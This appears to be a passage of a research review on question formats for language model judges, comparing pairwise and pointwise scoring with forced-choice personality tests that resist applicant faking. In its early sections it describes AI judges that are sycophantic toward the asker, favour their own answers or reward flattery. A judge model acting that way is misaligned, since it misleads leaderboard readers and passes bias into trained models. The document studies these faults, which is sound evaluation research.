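# Question formats that resist sycophancy and self-favoring bias in language model judges

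## Language model judges, forced-choice tests and the argument that links them

A language model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares or ranks answers, usually ones written by other language models. The judge receives a prompt containing the original question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. People use language model judges mainly because they cost less than human annotators, and they are also faster. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the method as a scalable way to approximate human annotators' judgments.

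In 2026, public rankings of AI models depend in good part on verdicts from language model judges. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, language models do some or all of the grading in at least four of them, and those four carry 45% of the weight. Some of this grading is simple. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, the judge only checks whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

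Other tests leave the judge much more to decide. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* covers 91 office tasks that end in a spreadsheet, a presentation or a memo. Some of its checks are pass or fail, such as whether the model followed the instructions and used the correct evidence. In others, the judge compares two models' work and answers questions such as "which one is more professionally presented?" The firm converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. It uses three models to judge these comparisons, to reduce bias toward submissions from a judge's own model or family. Such bias could affect the results because one of the judges, Claude Opus 5, is also on the leaderboard.

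Judges are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. A program can score computer code by running it, but it can't score an essay or a piece of advice that way. For such tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a judge that works from written criteria. It replaces the older kind of reward model, which learned from human annotations to output a single number. The model being trained acts as its own judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other production systems that use similar criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, and adds that companies often document the practice only in part. A biased judge misleads readers when it is used for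 a leaderboard, and when it is used in training, its bias can end up in the next model's behavior.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and two models reply.

- **Answer A:** "Starch recrystallizes faster in the cold, and that makes the crumb firm."
- **Answer B:** "What a sharp observation! Fridge air is extremely dry and pulls the moisture straight out of the loaf, which is without doubt why it hardens so quickly. Wrap it tightly in plastic and the problem disappears."

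Answer A is right and answer B is wrong, because even a tightly wrapped loaf firms up faster in the fridge. But answer B is longer, warmer in tone and more confident. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts most work on language model judges into three formats, and a judge can be given the bread question in any of them. Listwise ranking differs from pairwise comparison only when there are more than two answers, so the last row adds "Use a bread bin" as answer C.

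| Format | What the judge sees | Instruction | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | The question and one answer; the other answer goes into a separate prompt | Score this answer from 1 to 10 | A: 8, B: 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | The question, A and B | Say which answer is better | A |
| Listwise ranking | The question, A, B and C | Put the answers in order, best first | A, B, C |

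Pairwise comparison and listwise ranking are the comparative formats, meaning that the judge sees the answers together when it produces its verdict. Anyone can also pick a winner by comparing two pointwise scores afterwards, so the boundary with pointwise scoring is less sharp than it looks in the table.

A pointwise judge may use a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks one by one as met or unmet. Some pairwise judges can declare a tie, and some score each answer instead of picking a winner. Pointwise scores often tie even when the judge favors one answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the most likely score for each of two short stories is 5, but the averages of all possible scores, weighted by their probability, are 3.84 and 3.31.

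Comparative formats usually include order swapping, a precaution in which the judge sees the same pair twice, the second time in reverse order. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count the result as a tie if the two runs produce different winners. If one run produces a winner and the other a tie, the winner stands.

### What can go wrong with a verdict

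Researchers have catalogued many biases in language model judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes their common form as favoring answers with certain superficial characteristics over better answers. Three of these biases recur below, and the bread question can illustrate each one.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the evaluator can't tell from those choices which answer is better.

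A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. For example, a model that wrote answer B might pick B over answer A when a food chemist would choose A. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which does not count as self-preference.

A judge is sycophantic when it gives the verdict that the person asking appears to want. For example, it might pick A when it sees only the question and the two answers, then switch to B when the evaluator adds "I'm fairly sure B has it right." Experimenters provoke sycophancy in much the same way. *When Truth Is Overridden*, a 2025 study of how sycophancy arises inside models, puts a line such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question.

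Distractor features are a broader class of properties, such as length or a confident tone, that sway the judge without making an answer better. For example, a judge might choose answer B over answer A because B is longer and says "without doubt."

Sycophancy and self-favoring bias are easy to confuse with two faults known from research on human graders. The first is leniency, a tendency to score everything high, or its opposite, severity. The second is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities, as when a response's friendly opening raises its mark for accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) uses both ideas from educational measurement to audit models that grade essays, and points out that two judges can agree equally well with human scores while one is far harsher than the other.

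Leniency raises every answer's score, so a judge that adds two points to each still puts the answers in the right order. Position bias, self-preference and sycophancy raise one answer's score relative to another's and can change the winner. The halo effect occurs within a single answer, when a judge's impression of one quality influences its scores for the others. This is why the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) assess one criterion at a time in the main runs.

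Telling leniency from self-preference takes some arithmetic. Pombal and colleagues begin with the cases in which an answer fails a criterion and count how often the judge passes it anyway. They then divide the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models:

ratio = (wrong passes for own answers, as a share of own failures) ÷ (average of the same share for unrelated models)

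A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 30% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1, which means it is lenient but doesn't favor itself. If it passes 30% of its own and 20% of the others', the ratio is 1.5, and it favors itself. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favor them too.

### Pleasing the asker and rewarding flattery

"Sycophancy" in a judge can mean two faults that need different remedies. The judge may tailor its verdict to please the person who asks for it, or it may reward an answer that flatters the user who asked the original question.

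*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) contains a clear case of sycophancy. A model judges the conduct in an account unethical, but softens its view when the user presents the same account as their own story. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, start from the related oddity that developers increasingly use as graders the same models that readily give way when a user argues back.

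A judge might also reward flattery inside an answer, scoring answer B higher because it opens by praising the user, even if the evaluator has expressed no opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this preference could arise. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that "agreement is good," and a model trained against that reward will then agree more. The judge in this case trains another model to flatter without flattering anyone itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that asks for a rating, from 1 to 5, of how likely a judge that over-weights a given value is to make the trained model more sycophantic.

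Deleting the evaluator's opinion from the prompt stops a judge from agreeing with it to please the asker, but the judge may still favor answers that contain flattery. In the rest of this report, "sycophancy" in a judge means pleasing the asker, and flattery inside an answer counts as a distractor feature.

### Faking and the forced-choice item

Psychologists met a similar problem much earlier, in people describing themselves. Some test takers fake, which means they answer to look good instead of describing themselves accurately. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) defines faking as intentional distortion for the sake of some benefit. The benefit is usually a job. An applicant who fakes can outrank honest applicants, which can lead the employer to hire the wrong person. Other people have reason to look worse than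 they are. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* (Tsaousis and Al-Owidha, 2024) gives the example of defendants in criminal cases who want to seem more disturbed than they are.

The ordinary personality test makes this easy, because it presents one statement at a time. A forced-choice test requires the respondent to choose between statements or rank them, with no way to endorse them all. Here is one item of each kind, with statements from Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*:

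| Rating item | Forced-choice item |
|---|---|
| "Get chores done right away." How accurate is this of you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate)? | Which is more accurate of you: "Get chores done right away" or "Make friends easily"? |

An applicant who wants to impress will answer 7 to the rating item, and would answer 7 to "Make friends easily" as well. The forced-choice item prevents this by making the applicant choose between the two statements. Neither choice looks better, because both statements score 8.07 for social desirability on a scale from 1 to 9. Okada and colleagues averaged 60 ratings of each statement from two language models to get these scores. Matching means putting together options that are equal on the quality that would otherwise bias the choice.

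A forced-choice test can pair statements with very different scores. The same collection includes "Remain calm under pressure," which scores 9.00, and "Often feel blue," which scores 1.63. If a test asked applicants to choose between these two, every applicant would know which one to pick.

Test-makers vary the number of statements and what respondents do with them. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) lists three tasks: picking the best match, ranking all the statements, and marking the ones most and least like oneself. Okada and colleagues use a graded version, in which the respondent rates on a 7-point scale how much more accurate one statement is than the other.

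A drawback of forced choice is that it can produce ipsative scores, which show only how a person's traits stand relative to one another, because every person's total is the same. Normative scores allow comparison between people. Tsaousis and Al-Owidha explain the constant total with a block of statements in which "most like me" earns two points, "least like me" earns none and each of the others earns one. If the block has four statements, every respondent gets four points from it, whatever they choose.

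### The argument

The resemblance between an applicant and a biased judge suggests an obvious remedy, and other researchers have noticed parts of it. Okada and colleagues propose that sycophancy is a form of desirability-seeking, aimed at one user where faking aims at social norms in general. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, names leniency among the faults of rating scales and comparative judgment as a potential cure. Put together, the case for comparative formats runs like this:

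1. Forced choice reduces faking in people.
2. It does so because test-makers match the options on whatever tempts the respondent.
3. Language models respond to the format as people do.
4. The biases of a language model judge are of the kind that matching cancels.

Therefore, comparative formats should make language model judges fairer than pointwise scoring does.

The sections below test the premises in turn. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people, and the evidence for them comes from psychology. Premise 3 concerns models that fill in questionnaires about themselves. Premise 4 has to hold for each of position bias, distractor features, self-preference and sycophancy, and it could easily hold for some but not others.

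Premise 3 requires only that whatever biases a model toward an option should lose its effect when both options have it equally. Martínez and Salgado treat faking as motivated behavior, but the argument doesn't require a model to have motives.

Even if premise 2 is true, it weakens the case for the conclusion. If forced choice works because the options are matched, there is no reason to expect the same benefit from comparing unmatched options. Personality test designers select the statements, measure how attractive they are and pair those that are similarly attractive. People who run a language model judge generally take whatever two models wrote, without matching the answers for length, warmth or confidence.

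Premise 4 also depends on the source of the temptation. An evaluator could in principle equalize length and tone, since these are properties of the answers. The order of the answers is set in the prompt, and only one of two answers can come first. The asker's opinion comes from outside the answers and may favor one of them however similar they are.

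## How a comparison between matched options cancels a bias

The case for matching starts from a rule for how people compare things, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He imagined an observer comparing two samples of handwriting, A and B, which make impressions of excellence with strengths a and b. The observer judges A to be better if a − b is positive, and B if it is negative. Thurstone thought the same rule applied to lifted weights, shades of gray and children's drawings.

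In a forced-choice personality test, respondents choose between statements based on how well each one seems to describe them. Someone who feels that "Make friends easily" fits better than "Get chores done right away" will pick it, whether both fit well or both fit badly.

Brown, Inceoglu and Lin, in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*, add a bias to this rule. Their paper is about feedback on managers from bosses, peers and subordinates, but the algebra applies to any comparison. Let tA and tB be the true values of the two options, meaning the values that would decide the choice if there were no bias. Let f be the strength of the push, such as an applicant's wish to look good. The weights wA and wB show how strongly the push acts on each option. The values that decide the choice are then:

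A: tA + wA × f

B: tB + wB × f

Subtracting one from the other gives:

difference = (tA − tB) + (wA − wB) × f

The tester wants to know tA − tB. The rest is bias, which disappears for every value of f only when the weights are equal. Matching is attractive because it removes this bias without requiring the tester to measure or reduce how badly an applicant wants the job.

Suppose statement A has a true value of 0.2 for some applicant and statement B has a true value of 0.6, so B describes the applicant better. The push to look good is 1.

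| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | B |
| Push with weights 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | B |
| Push with weights 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 | A |

When the two statements are almost equally flattering, the applicant still gives the honest answer, even though the push has raised both values a great deal. When B is much less flattering, with a weight below 0.6 in this example, the applicant switches to A. So the match doesn't have to be perfect, but the leftover bias has to be smaller than the true difference. If an applicant finds the two statements almost equally true, even a small mismatch can change the answer.

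Real choices are less regular than this. Thurstone noticed that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and concluded that the impressions fluctuate. In the simplest version of the law, each impression varies independently around its usual value with a standard deviation of 1. The applicant in the table would then pick A 39% of the time when honest, 42% of the time with the well-matched pair and 61% of the time with the badly matched one.

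Brown and colleagues also show that a comparison removes a bias that scales values as well as one that shifts them. If a person multiplies every true value by a positive number c and then adds d, the difference becomes c × (tA − tB), which has the same sign as tA − tB. Both c and d need to be the same only within a block, the set of statements that the respondent compares. A test can therefore group flattering statements in one block and unflattering ones in another.

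### What the comparison adds to the subtraction

A tester could also cancel a bias without a forced choice, by asking the same applicant to rate two statements separately and subtracting one rating from the other. If the bias shifts both ratings equally, the subtraction removes it. Ratings fail with applicants for other reasons, including that the scale has a maximum. If an applicant gives both statements the maximum of 7, the ratings don't show any difference between them.

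The other reason is that employers compare people, who differ in how much they fake. Suppose an honest applicant has a true value of 0.5 on "Get chores done right away," and a faker has a true value of 0.2 but adds f = 1 by faking. On a rating scale, the faker scores higher, 1.2 to 0.5. A forced-choice item compares two statements within one person, and f is the same for both statements, so it cancels.

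A single language model judge usually scores all the answers, so its leniency doesn't change their order unless the scores bunch at the top of the scale. Comparative formats therefore have less shared bias to remove from a judge's rankings than forced choice has to remove from a personality test.

### Where the push acts

A comparison cancels a bias that affects both options equally, but not one that favors a single option, such as a judge's preference for its own answer. Comparing options can also introduce a new bias, because the judge may prefer an option for where it appears on the page.

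| Where the push acts | What it adds to A − B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on both options | 0 | A lenient judge |
| On option A only | +f | A judge that likes long answers, when only A is long |
| On whichever option comes first | +f if A is first, −f if B is first | A judge that prefers the first answer |

Thurstone described a case in which a bias affects both options equally. When an observer in a generous mood compares two handwriting samples, both seem a little better than usual, so the difference between them stays about the same.

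When a bias pushes only one option, the weights are unequal and one of them is zero. In the bread example, answer B is longer and more confident than answer A, and putting them side by side doesn't remove that difference. The push would also be present in pointwise scoring, and the algebra gives no reason to expect it to shrink in a comparison. The algebra also doesn't show whether the weights change when a judge sees both answers at once.

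Position bias is different because it doesn't arise in pointwise scoring, where the prompt contains only one answer. Suppose A's true quality minus B's is −0.4, and the judge has a bias of 0.5 toward whichever answer comes first. The judge then picks A when A comes first (+0.1) and B when B comes first (−0.9). Matching the answers can't remove this bias, because it doesn't come from anything in them. If anything, matching makes the problem worse, since position is more likely to determine the choice when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

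Thurstone noticed that comparing two options can also exaggerate the difference between them, because a specimen that looks unusually fine tends to make the one beside it look a little worse. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and stronger for simple ones such as weights and grays.

### How test builders match statements

To match statements, a test builder needs to estimate how attractive each one is, and the most direct way is to ask people. Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, used the Big Five Triplets, a questionnaire on neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness in which respondents rank three statements at a time. Its developers first had 33 psychology students rate 213 statements for social desirability, defined as fulfilling societal norms and expectations.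 One example in the instructions was "In the bus I offer my seat to old people."

The developers then grouped statements that had similar ratings but measured different traits. Mixing traits makes the ranking informative, because an applicant who ranks the conscientious statement first has to rank the sociable one lower. This produced 20 triplets, 13 of them desirable, four neutral and three undesirable. One undesirable triplet combines "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself" with a statement about having no interest in the problems of others, so no ranking makes the applicant look good.

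Some builders skip the desirability ratings and match statements on people's average self-ratings. This is simpler, but Wetzel and colleagues point out that the average also depends on how common a behavior is. Many people may agree with a statement because it is true of them rather than because it is flattering.

Mismatched blocks can also increase the bias. An unflattering statement has a negative weight, because the wish to look good pushes the applicant away from it. If A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of −1, both pushes favor choosing A. Their combined effect, wA − wB, is 2, which is twice as strong as the push on either statement alone.

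Brown and colleagues cite *Forced-choice assessments of personality for selection* (Heggestad, Morrison and colleagues, 2006) as an example of what happens when a block combines statements of very unequal appeal. Wetzel and colleagues summarize the study as finding that forced choice reduced the rise in average scores when people faked, except on conscientiousness. But faking distorted the ranking of individuals as much as it did on a rating scale, and an employer who hires the top-ranked applicants needs that ranking to be right.

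That result on its own doesn't show that unequal appeal was the cause. For a better test, Wetzel and colleagues changed the matching and kept everything else the same. They made a second version of their questionnaire in which seven of the 20 triplets contained one attractive statement among less attractive ones. In the triplet above, for instance, "I warm up to others quickly" replaced "I am a loner." About 600 people took each version, first honestly and then as if applying for a master's program in psychology.

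Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, analyzed these answers block by block. A block of three statements can be ranked in six orders. If fakers can't tell which order looks best, their answers should spread evenly over all six, and if they can, their answers should concentrate on one or two. Frick used this unevenness to measure how easy each block is to fake. All seven altered blocks were easier to fake than the matched originals. In one of them, fakers mostly ranked the attractive new statement first and disagreed only about the order of the other two.

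### The conflict between matching and measuring

Subtraction removes whatever two options share, and that can include something the tester wanted to measure. Suppose one statement reflects conscientiousness (C) and the other extraversion (E), each with a strength of 0.8. Leaving out constants and random error, the difference is:

0.8 × C − 0.8 × E

A person who scores +1 on both traits and a person who scores −1 on both each get a difference of 0, so the item can't distinguish them, although the first is far more conscientious and outgoing.

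Test builders can recover some of this information with mixed keying. A positively keyed statement is one where agreement indicates more of the trait, and a negatively keyed statement is one where agreement indicates less. If the extraversion statement is now "I stay in the background," its strength is −0.8 and the difference becomes:

0.8 × C + 0.8 × E

The two people now score +1.6 and −1.6. This is why builders who want to compare people's scores like to include blocks that mix the two directions.

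For most traits, the negatively keyed statement is also the less flattering one, so mixing the directions tends to bring back the unequal weights that matching was meant to remove. Many builders therefore mix the directions in only a minority of blocks, and in those blocks they use mildly attractive and mildly unattractive statements instead of extreme ones.

Researchers disagree about how serious the conflict is. Some argue that statements keyed in opposite directions can't be matched on desirability, because respondents will see which ones are positively keyed and prefer them. Wetzel and colleagues reply that no one has offered empirical evidence for this, and that all but one of their own triplets mixed the two directions while matching on rated desirability. They cite a triplet in which a third of the participants ranked the negatively keyed statement, "I stay in the background," above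 both "I tend to be very particular about things" and "I have a vivid imagination."

But those participants were answering honestly. When Frick examined how the same people answered when faking, this triplet was one of the easier ones to fake, and the most common order put "I stay in the background" last. So the three statements were not equally attractive to applicants, despite their equal ratings. The objection looks stronger than Wetzel and colleagues allowed, at least for this triplet.

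In simulations by Bäckström and Björklund (2023), reported in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, a long forced-choice test with mixed keying gave the same information about people as an ordinary rating scale, including their tendency to give socially desirable answers. On this view, mixed keying restores the bias along with the information about overall trait levels. Bäckström and Björklund propose rewording the statements to sound neither good nor bad, which would help in either format. In the equation, rewording makes both weights small, while matching only makes them equal.

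### Whether the weights stay equal

In the equation, the weights are fixed properties of the statements. Test builders estimate them once, from one group of raters, and then use them for everyone who takes the test. This may not work, for several reasons.

A statement's desirability depends on the job. Wetzel and colleagues cite an experiment by Pauls and Crost in which people faked differently when they imagined applying to be a manager than when they imagined applying to be a nurse. Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the "ideal" personality response*, asked 436 people how the ideal applicant would answer, and varied both the job and how closely the statements were matched. People agreed only slightly about the ideal answer in the most closely matched blocks, and noticeably more as the matching got worse. Even in the closely matched blocks, the desirability of statements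 differed between jobs.

A test designer may not need a new test for every job. Wetzel and colleagues describe a study by Converse and others, who built versions of a test from different sets of desirability ratings and asked people to fake an application to the police. Versions based on ratings for applicants to other jobs did not do notably worse than the police version, but the version based on general desirability did. It seems to matter more that the raters have a job application in mind than which job it is.

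A statement's appeal can also depend on the statements grouped with it. Raters usually see statements one at a time, while applicants see them in blocks and may notice small differences that the separate ratings missed. *Influence of Context on Item Parameters in Forced-Choice Personality Assessments* (Lin and Brown, 2016) examined whether a statement keeps its measurement properties when it is grouped with different statements, and Wetzel and colleagues cite it as evidence that perceived desirability can shift with the grouping. Frick's results also suggest this. In every matched triplet, fakers preferred some orders to others. In one they agreed that "I like to talk to strangers" should come first, and in another that "I love big parties" should come last.

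The instructions may partly explain this. The students who rated the statements were thinking of general social norms, whereas the participants had read a description of the ideal psychology student, including punctuality and an interest in people. Frick concludes that matching on separate ratings is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends also testing the finished blocks on people who are trying to fake.

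Two options can count as matched because their average ratings are equal, even if they aren't matched for any individual applicant. Suppose half the applicants find A more flattering than B by 0.4, and the other half find B more flattering by the same amount. Across the whole group, the biases roughly cancel and average scores hardly move. But each applicant is still biased toward the option they find more flattering, which can change how applicants rank against each other.

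The desirability ratings for the Big Five Triplets had a reliability of 0.99 when averaged across all 33 students. By the standard conversion formula, a single student's ratings had a reliability of roughly 0.75. The students mostly agreed about desirability, but averaging hides the differences between them.

People with higher cognitive ability may also be better at finding the more attractive option. Wetzel and colleagues cite a study by Vasilopoulos and others in which cognitive ability was related to forced-choice scores when people faked but not when they answered honestly. In Wetzel and colleagues' own data, the favorability of people's faked profiles correlated with their scores on a short numerical intelligence test at −0.04 for the matched questionnaire, 0.11 for the one with seven altered triplets and 0.09 for the rating scale. We would expect this pattern if good matching left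 little for able fakers to exploit. However, the correlations are all small, the test was optional, and many of those who took it were psychology students, whom German universities select for high grades.

Frick also questions the idea of a push. In the equation, every answer is a blend of the truth and the wish to look good, so once the push cancels, the answer depends only on the truth. In Frick's model, a person either answers a block honestly or fakes it, and someone who fakes it ignores the truth altogether. Matching still helps, because people are less likely to fake a block when no order looks best, but those who fake it anyway may answer at random. The model assumes that people deterred from faking will answer honestly, but Frick notes that they might instead look harder for some difference in desirability. If they do, a well-matched block can stop fakers from gaining an advantage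 without revealing much about what they are really like.

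## What forced choice does to faking and rater bias in people

Matching should in theory deny fakers an advantage, but whether it does depends on how people respond when they can't easily see which answer looks best. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with people describing themselves on personality tests. They have also tried forced choice with people rating others, such as employees rating their boss, which is closer to what a language model judge does.

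### How researchers measure faking

A single set of answers doesn't show how much the person faked, so researchers compare answers from people with and without a reason to fake.

In an instructed-faking experiment, participants pretend to apply for a job and try to make the best impression they can. Some experiments test the same people twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to fake, to measure how much each person's answers change. Others give each set of instructions to a separate group. Both designs measure how much people can fake, which may be more than real applicants do. Martínez and Salgado add that personality scores change a little between any two sittings, and that some of this change can be counted as faking when the same people are tested twice.

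Other studies compare real applicants with people who already hold the job and have less to gain. These studies show what happens in actual hiring, but the groups may differ for reasons other than faking, such as selection, turnover and how seriously people take the test (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021, *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*).

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose honest respondents average 50 on a conscientiousness scale with a standard deviation of 10. If fakers average 55, the effect size is 0.5, and the average faker outscores about 69% of honest respondents. An effect size of 0 means no inflation, and a negative one means scores fell.

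Estimates of how much people fake depend heavily on the study design. Huber and colleagues summarize two meta-analyses of faking on ordinary rating scales. When the same people answered honestly and then faked on instruction, their extraversion scores rose by 0.54 and their conscientiousness scores by 0.89. Real applicants scored only 0.13 and 0.52 higher than non-applicants, respectively.

### How much forced choice reduces inflation

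*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, gives the most encouraging estimate. It covers studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Scores averaged only 0.06 higher when the stakes were high. They rose less when test designers balanced the statements on social desirability and scored the answers normatively. They rose more for traits highly relevant to the job.

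Martínez and Salgado question Cao and Drasgow's figure of 0.06. More than 120,000 of the people behind it came from a single study of an army selection test. The "honest" group took the test alongside measures that counted toward selection, and nobody told them that this one was only for research. If they were also trying to impress, the study compared two groups of fakers, and the small difference between them is weak evidence about the format. Martínez and Salgado also object that Cao and Drasgow counted people twice when the same people answered under both conditions.

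Martínez and Salgado's own meta-analysis covers 82 samples with 106,266 people and reports each trait separately. The table shows their results for quasi-ipsative tests, which supplied most of the data. Scores on these tests are partly relative but don't add up to the same total for everyone. The rating-scale columns are averages they calculated from earlier meta-analyses. The "told to fake" columns cover experiments that tested the same people twice.

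| Trait | Told to fake, rating scale | Told to fake, forced choice | Real applicants, rating scale | Real applicants, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Among real job applicants, forced choice resists faking well on four of the five traits. The exception is conscientiousness, which is relevant to almost any job. Applicants inflated it about as much on forced-choice tests (0.35) as on rating scales (0.37).

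Fully ipsative tests fix the total score across traits, so a gain on one trait requires a loss on another. When the same people took one honestly and then faked, their scores rose by 1.08 on conscientiousness and fell by 0.49 on agreeableness. A small average change across traits can therefore hide a lot of faking.

Martínez and Salgado recommend quasi-ipsative tests to employers. After correcting for measurement error, they estimate that conscientiousness scores in these experiments were inflated by 1.27 on ipsative tests and 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones. But the 1.27 is based on six samples with 366 people in total. The order reverses in experiments with separate honest and faking groups (0.20 for ipsative tests and 0.64 for quasi-ipsative ones) and among real applicants (0.15 and 0.43). The case for quasi-ipsative tests therefore looks weak for conscientiousness, the trait employers care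 about most.

The rating-scale and forced-choice columns also come from different studies, with different statements, jobs and people. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, avoided this problem by including only studies that had equivalent tests in both formats. Faking raised scores by 0.75 on the rating scales and 0.41 on the forced-choice tests, or by 0.99 and 0.61 for traits that were desirable in the situation. This is probably the fairest estimate available, and it suggests that forced choice removes a little under half of the inflation.

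### How much of the reduction comes from matching

An average over many tests can't show whether matching is responsible. The experiment by Wetzel and colleagues is better suited to this because it compared a version with all 20 triplets matched to one with seven mismatched. When participants faked, their conscientiousness scores rose by 1.62 on the rating scale, 0.63 on the partly mismatched version and 0.47 on the fully matched one.

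Six of the seven replacement statements measured agreeableness, extraversion or conscientiousness. The mismatched version was easier to fake on those same three traits, by 0.67, 0.38 and 0.21 respectively in the main analysis, while the two versions hardly differed on neuroticism and openness. This pattern is hard to explain except by the matching.

The mismatched version, in which 13 of the 20 triplets were still matched, showed most of the improvement over the rating scale. This might suggest that forcing a choice helps more than matching does, but the experiment didn't test a forced-choice format with no matching.

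To estimate how much a perfect faker could gain, Wetzel and colleagues also asked experts to fill in the questionnaire as the ideal applicant would. The experts' answers would have raised conscientiousness by 3.06 on the rating scale but by only 0.74 on the matched forced-choice version.

Matching paired statements more closely on desirability doesn't always reduce faking. Huber and colleagues gave 652 online workers a test of 15 work-related traits, either on a rating scale or as 100 pairs of statements. A computer picked the pairs using a desirability score from 0 to 1 for each statement. The scores within a pair could differ by at most 0.10 in the strict version and 0.20 in the relaxed version. Some participants answered both honestly and while posing as the ideal employee. Faking raised the average trait by 0.81 on the rating scale, 0.28 on the relaxed version and 0.27 on the strict one.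 Both versions were fairly well matched, so the experiment may only show that improving a good match helps little. Huber and colleagues suggest repeating it with a bigger gap between the two limits.

Fakers also changed tactics between the two formats, which the averages of 0.28 and 0.27 don't show. On the rating scale, they raised their scores on all 15 traits. On the strict forced-choice version, they raised cooperativeness by 0.76, ambition by 0.69 and drive by 0.56, but their scores for sensitivity and social awareness fell by about 0.2. When the two statements in a pair looked equally good in general, fakers apparently chose the one they thought an employer would prefer.

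In *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016), 1,559 respondents answered questionnaires about vocational interests while pretending to want a particular job. They exaggerated their interest in the field that matched the job. Forced choice reduced exaggeration in other fields, but not in the matching field.

Matching on general desirability therefore leaves fakers free to use any other cue that separates the options.

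### Whether less inflation means better prediction

Employers care more about whether scores predict who will do well than about how high the scores are. Psychologists call this predictive power criterion-related validity and measure it as the correlation between test scores and an outcome such as job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

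Some psychologists think faking does little harm by this standard. Huber and colleagues trace this view to work from the 1990s, including a paper by Ones and others. The main evidence is that scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability still predict job performance in real employment settings, where some people presumably fake.

Faking may even carry useful information. To fake well, an applicant has to work out what the employer wants, and someone who can do that may also be good at the job. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Klehe and others in which applicants' tendency to present themselves as an ideal employee was related to their job performance. Their ability to identify what the assessors were looking for fully explained the relationship.

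Personality tests still predict outcomes when people fake, but less well. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest group and one group that had a motive to fake. Validity was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated groups, depending on the trait, which left them with 64% to 72% of the honest groups' validity. Those figures imply a drop from about 0.2 to around 0.14. Validity was also lower in the 25 pairs with real applicants, and when the outcome was managers' ratings of job performance.

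So faking lowers a personality test's already modest validity by roughly a third. A format that prevents faking could restore at most that third, and the evidence on whether forced choice does so is mixed.

In their comparison of equivalent tests, Speer and colleagues found that the two formats had similar validity overall, but that forced choice had higher validity when people faked. Wetzel and colleagues mention an experiment by Christiansen and others with a similar result. When participants faked an application for a customer service job, their forced-choice scores were still moderately related to their supervisors' ratings of them, but their rating-scale scores were not related at all.

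Three other experiments found no such advantage:

- Wetzel and colleagues correlated personality scores with outcomes such as health and life satisfaction. The average correlation was 0.19 for the matched version, 0.26 for the mismatched version and 0.22 for the rating scale when people were honest. When they faked, it fell to about 0.10 in all three.
- Cao found that faking made interest scores less valid, and that forced choice did not reduce the loss.
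- Huber and colleagues found an average validity of 0.15 for all three of their formats under honest instructions. Under faking instructions it was still 0.15 for the rating scale, and it was 0.09 and 0.14 for the relaxed and strict forced-choice versions. The differences were not statistically significant.

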